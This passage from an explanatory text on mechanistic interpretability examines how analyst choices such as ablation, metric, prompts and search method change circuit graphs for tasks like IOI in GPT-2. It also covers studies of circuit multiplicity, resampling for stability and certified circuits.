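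Claude guessed a mechanism similar to the one the study found for a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, though it showed no sign of remembering the study. Researchers have studied only a few simple tasks in this detail, and the likely explanations are not hard to guess.

To see how much the assistant relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy on the IOI circuit hardly changed at moderate noise but fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain its performance. The assistant may have stayed accurate at moderate noise by using its memory or by still finding the pattern in the noisy data.

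The published answer can also be wrong. An earlier study had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the assistant's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Scoring the assistant on agreement with the published answer would have penalised it for noticing the problem.

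One proposed test needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The test uses the size of the change as a distance between heads, and scores groups of heads from −1 to 1 by how much closer the members are to each other than to other heads. The published groups for the IOI circuit scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups. This supports the claim that the heads in each group do similar work, but it can't show whether the description of that work is correct.

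## How far the diagram depends on the analyst's choices

An analyst has to make at least seven choices before drawing the first arrow in a graph of the Mary and John task. Published studies have used every option in this table.

| Choice | Two defensible options | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | one order of names, or both | which words the arrows connect |
| Corrupted prompts | swap the two names, or use three unrelated ones | whether the graph shows how the model notices a repeated name |
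| Ablation | zeros, or values from corrupted prompts | whether connections that carry grammar or position appear |
| Metric | logit difference, or KL divergence | whether harmful heads survive the search |
| Search method | ACDC, or EAP-IG | which of several interchangeable routes appear |
| Size | 10 edges, or 500 | whether weak connections appear |
| Level of detail | one node per head, or one per head and position | whether opposite effects at different words cancel |

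Seven choices with only two options each allow 128 different analyses. If these produce very different graphs, a single published graph depends as much on the analyst's choices as on the model.

### Scores that move with the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit for the IOI task, which had originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

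Small changes to the test moved this score above 100% or below 0%. Ablating the edges outside the circuit, instead of the heads, raised the score. Ablating edges at specific token positions, which most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed, gave a median well over 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered the score.

Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the result. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) ÷ 2, or 138%.

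Miller and colleagues found scores of tens of thousands of percent on some single prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traces these scores to division by a number close to zero. If the full model's output is nearly the same on the clean and corrupted prompts, a tiny gap between circuit and model becomes an enormous percentage. In the paper's experiments, the prompts with the worst scores tended to have small gaps between circuit and model before the division. Extreme scores on single prompts are therefore weak evidence against a circuit. However, division by a near-zero number doesn't explain why the average score changes with the ablation.

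A tiny artificial model shows one way the choice of replacement value can change which edges look necessary. The model computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x", and one of its edges carries only each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge looks unnecessary when its value is replaced with one from another prompt (a corrupted value). Replacing the value with zeros removes the position information, which makes the edge look essential. Conmy and colleagues had judged ACDC against the edges needed under zeroing, so it seemed to do badly with corrupted values. When Miller and colleagues judged it against the edges needed under corruption, it recovered the circuit perfectly.

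The choice of ablation therefore partly determines what the graph explains, and two graphs made with different ablations can differ and both be right. On the IOI task, setting activations to zero gives a graph of how the model produces the right name, including how it predicts that a name should come next. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name is needed, so the graph shows only how the model picks "Mary".

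### Thousands of analyses of one task

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much analysts could disagree about how GPT-2 small performs the IOI task. The motive was legal, since the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and a circuit would be poor documentation if a second analyst using the same tool might submit an incompatible one.

Mahale varied seven choices: the search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random sample of prompts. All the options came from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lies mostly in the early, middle or late layers.

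Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements about the circuit 73% of the time. The most common statement, given by 41% of analyses, was that the circuit was large and in the early layers. The next, given by 28%, was that it was small and in the late layers. The choice of metric had the most influence, but two analyses that used the same metric still disagreed 59% of the time.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of the same size, the disagreement rate was 0.2746, compared with 0.4230 for random sets of edges. The searches therefore found real information about the model, but not enough for analysts to agree.

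For graphs small enough to read, the disagreement rate is higher than the average of 0.2746. Circuits of 5,000 edges or more lower that average because they always gave the same statement. Between 10 and 200 edges, the disagreement rate was 34–58%, compared with 64–73% for random sets.

Mahale also compared the edges themselves, using the Jaccard index:

overlap = edges in both circuits ÷ edges in either circuit

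If two ten-edge graphs share seven edges, they have 13 distinct edges between them, so their overlap is 7 ÷ 13, or 54%. Mahale's median overlap was 4%. It was this low partly because about 18% of the pairs consisted of a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge one, which can't overlap by more than 0.1%.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) isolated the effect of the prompt sample by repeating the search on 100 new datasets, each drawn with replacement from the same prompts. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56.

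An edge near the cut-off can easily fall on either side of it when the sample changes, because edge scores vary between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its average. EAP's estimates often varied by more than their average.

In Mahale's study, by contrast, the sample of prompts hardly affected the statements. The two results are compatible because many edges can change without most of the circuit moving from the early layers to the late ones.

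Méloux and colleagues also changed the search settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For the IOI task, one circuit's overlap with the most typical circuit was 0.07. However, these circuits had 3 to 12 edges and failed to match the model's answer on at least 69% of prompts, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how many working circuits exist.

### Searching for a second circuit

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for working circuits that differ as much as possible. They first found one circuit by training a switch for each edge, then repeated the search with an extra penalty for reusing that circuit's edges.

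On the IOI task, this gave circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both predicted the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of edges of those sizes would share about 46. In 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, compared with 20 edges without the penalty.

Chen and colleagues conclude that one task can have many valid circuits and that all of them are present during normal operation. Their results leave room for doubt about the second claim. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, although about 93% of the second circuit's edges were still there. If the second circuit were an independent route to the answer, accuracy should have stayed much higher. The second circuit may depend on the few edges it shares with the first, or it may work only when everything else is set to zero.

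Their smallest circuit supports the same conclusion. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. The circuit outputs the right name 86.7% of the time, even though head 10.7 is a negative name-mover, which normally lowers the score of "Mary".

A likely explanation is that zeroing the head's query and key inputs makes it attend equally to every word. It then lowers each name's score once for every appearance, and "John" appears twice. This method gives the right answer without the S-inhibition heads or the name-movers, so it can't be the main way the intact model does the task.

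Circuits agreed more under stricter tests, but they still differed. With edge pruning and corrupted values, the lowest overlap between circuits was 0.06 when the goal was only to choose the right name, and 0.34 when the goal was to match the model's whole output distribution. Chen and colleagues also changed the order in which ACDC tests the heads within a layer, an order that does not affect the model's computation. With corrupted values, the resulting circuits had 174 edges in common, about half the number in the average circuit.

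### Other wordings of the same task

Two analysts may also choose different example sentences. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in a sentence or turning active sentences into passive ones. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, keeping 5% of the model's edges, and tested it on the other variants.

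A circuit failed to transfer if it did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. For the IOI task, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions.

One large drop came from a task in which the prompt lists the object in each box and the model has to name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

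Adding more varied prompts doesn't solve the problem, because a search can merge several mechanisms into one graph. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing the box task with addition. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit from the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but these scores don't reveal that it combined two mechanisms. Almost all its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits.

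One proposed method scores every edge on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores, and finds a circuit for each cluster. The model may use a different mechanism for each cluster, but this still needs testing.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports an even sharper split in GPT-2 small, where the sentence templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between groups. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models also used different circuits for different templates.

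Méloux and colleagues seem to contradict this, because their circuits had an average overlap of 0.80 after they reworded the prompts. But they averaged scores over whole datasets, while the template study found a separate circuit for each prompt. Méloux and colleagues also didn't reword the agreement prompts, where the split was clear.

### Do different edges mean a different mechanism?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that analysts often read too much into differences between circuits. In its main task, five Pythia models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by following "A B C D … A B C" with "D". Four word sets each covered one frequency band, from rare to common, and a fifth mixed the bands. ACDC searched for circuits using three samples of each set.

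Circuits for different word-frequency bands had different edges, but the researchers found little evidence that the models used separate mechanisms for rare and common words. They started with the edges that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one band. The added edges helped the other bands 81–97% as much as the band they came from. In all but the smallest model, edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

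The test can detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Using the same procedure, they found circuits that differed in function as well as structure.

Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* were not interchangeable, because they got different prompts right. The evidence is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

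kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts will agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60%, almost exactly the rate expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.015.

This reply is weaker than it seems. Mahale's smallest circuits were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two names. The largest were right about 95% of the time, and for these a low kappa shows only that their few mistakes fell on different prompts, not how they reached their correct answers. The copying circuits, by contrast, recovered at least 80% of each model's accuracy, except in the smallest model.

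*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) also found that different circuits in protein models shared a common core. The researchers studied how the model ESM-3 fills in a missing amino acid when the same segment appears elsewhere in the protein. They corrupted the other copy in four ways, including shuffling it, masking it and replacing each amino acid with a similar one.

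Of the four kinds of corruption, replacements gave the smallest circuits, and the other circuits contained most of the same components. Each circuit worked about as well when the researchers tested it with a different kind of corruption. They concluded that the choice of corruption affected a circuit's size more than its mechanism. But all four corruptions destroyed the same information, the match between the two copies. Corrupted prompts that remove different information, as some of those for the IOI task do, could change the mechanism that appears.

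### Different measures of sameness

These studies disagree partly because they compare different things.

| Study | What had to stay the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | edges, after resampling the prompts | average overlap of 0.56 |
| Mahale | a statement about location and size | differed for 27% of pairs of equal size |
| Chen and colleagues | edges, in circuits pushed apart | overlap of 0.04 with perfect accuracy |
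| Rai and colleagues | performance on other variants | 43 of 136 pairs transferred both ways |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | performance on rarer or commoner words | broad transfer |
| Pomerants and colleagues | components, and performance under other corruptions | a shared core |

Edge overlap is a poor guide to whether circuits work on each other's prompts. In Rai and colleagues' study, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs in which each circuit worked on the other's prompts, 0.55 for pairs in which only one did, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither did.

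Transfer has its own weakness, because a circuit that merges two mechanisms will transfer well to both tasks. The changes also differed in kind, since replacing common words with rare ones leaves the copying rule intact, while asking about the eighth box instead of the first may require a different way of finding the answer.

The diagram also depends on the level of detail the analyst chooses. Pomerants and colleagues searched for a circuit for the same task in each of five samples of proteins. Of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any of the five circuits, 149 (83%) appeared in at least four. Of the 9,461 single neurons that appeared in any circuit, only 3,394 (36%) appeared in at least four. Two competent analysts who use similar prompts and the same ablation may therefore agree on most of the important heads, but they should not expect to draw the same edges.

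### Showing which arrows recur

An analyst can at least show how stable a graph is. Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling, which works like this for a graph with green and red arrows:

1. Draw at least 100 datasets from the original prompts, with replacement.
2. Repeat the whole search on each one, including the cut-off.
3. Count how often each edge appears, and how often it is green or red.
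4. Draw the edges that recur, with their percentages, and report the average overlap between runs.
5. Repeat this with another reasonable ablation, metric or type of corrupted prompt, and show the graphs side by side.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8. Two graphs of ten arrows each would need to share at least nine to exceed that, since sharing eight gives an overlap of only 0.67.

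The third step matters because an edge can appear in every run and still change colour. Pomerants and colleagues drew the connections between groups of components, keeping only edges that appeared in at least four of five runs and dropping any whose sign changed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the edges selected in most runs, which raised the circuits' accuracy by about five percentage points.

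Colouring shared and unshared edges differently shows where two graphs differ. The analyst can then run each circuit on the other's prompts, add the unshared edges to the shared ones, and see on which prompts performance improves. These tests separate differences that matter to the task from those that only reflect the search.

Better scores can also reduce the variation. Where EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average gradient, CEAP, the method proposed in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, multiplies each gradient by the change during that step:

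CEAP score = Σ (change during step k × gradient at step k)

Suppose an edge's value rises by 0.9 in the first step, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 3. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average gradient, which gives 1 × 2 = 2. CEAP multiplies each step's rise by that step's gradient and adds the results, which gives 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. When the researchers compared circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

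### A guarantee for individual edges

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn resampling into a mathematical guarantee. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset at random, with probability p.
2. Run the search on the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this many times (they used 1,000) and count how often each edge appears.
4. Keep an edge if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, allowing for sampling error. Rule it out if it is absent from more than that share.
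5. Make no decision about the remaining edges, and leave them out of the graph.

The guarantee covers up to r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down

A changed prompt can't affect a run that deletes it. A run deletes all r changed prompts with probability pʳ, so the changes can lower an edge's frequency by at most 1 − pʳ. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, one change can lower it by at most 0.4, so an edge that appeared in more than 95% of runs still appears in more than 55%, a majority. Two changes could lower it by 0.64, enough to lose the majority, so the guarantee holds only for r = 1.

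Deleting more prompts gives a stronger guarantee. With p = 0.99, r rises to 59, but each search then uses only about 1% of the prompts, so the method needs a large dataset.

Anani and colleagues tested the method with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small. For the IOI task, the certified circuit reached perfect accuracy with 12.9% of the model's edges, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. For the Greater-Than task, it needed 1% instead of 4%. They tuned p and τ for each task and reported the best settings. The certified circuits still have about 4,200 and 325 edges, so stability alone doesn't make a graph readable.

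The guarantee is also limited. By the arithmetic above, an edge with a decision is sure to keep its majority after a change, but it may no longer pass the 95% threshold. An edge without a decision may pass the threshold after a change, so new arrows can appear. Because r counts individual prompts, a guarantee for one changed prompt doesn't apply when an analyst rewrites the whole dataset with a new template.

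The certificate also doesn't cover the other choices in the table at the start of this section. Changing the ablation, metric, type of corrupted prompt, search method or target size creates a different procedure, which needs its own certificate. A certificate doesn't show that an edge is correct, because the method will certify a mistake if the search makes the same one on almost every subset of the prompts.
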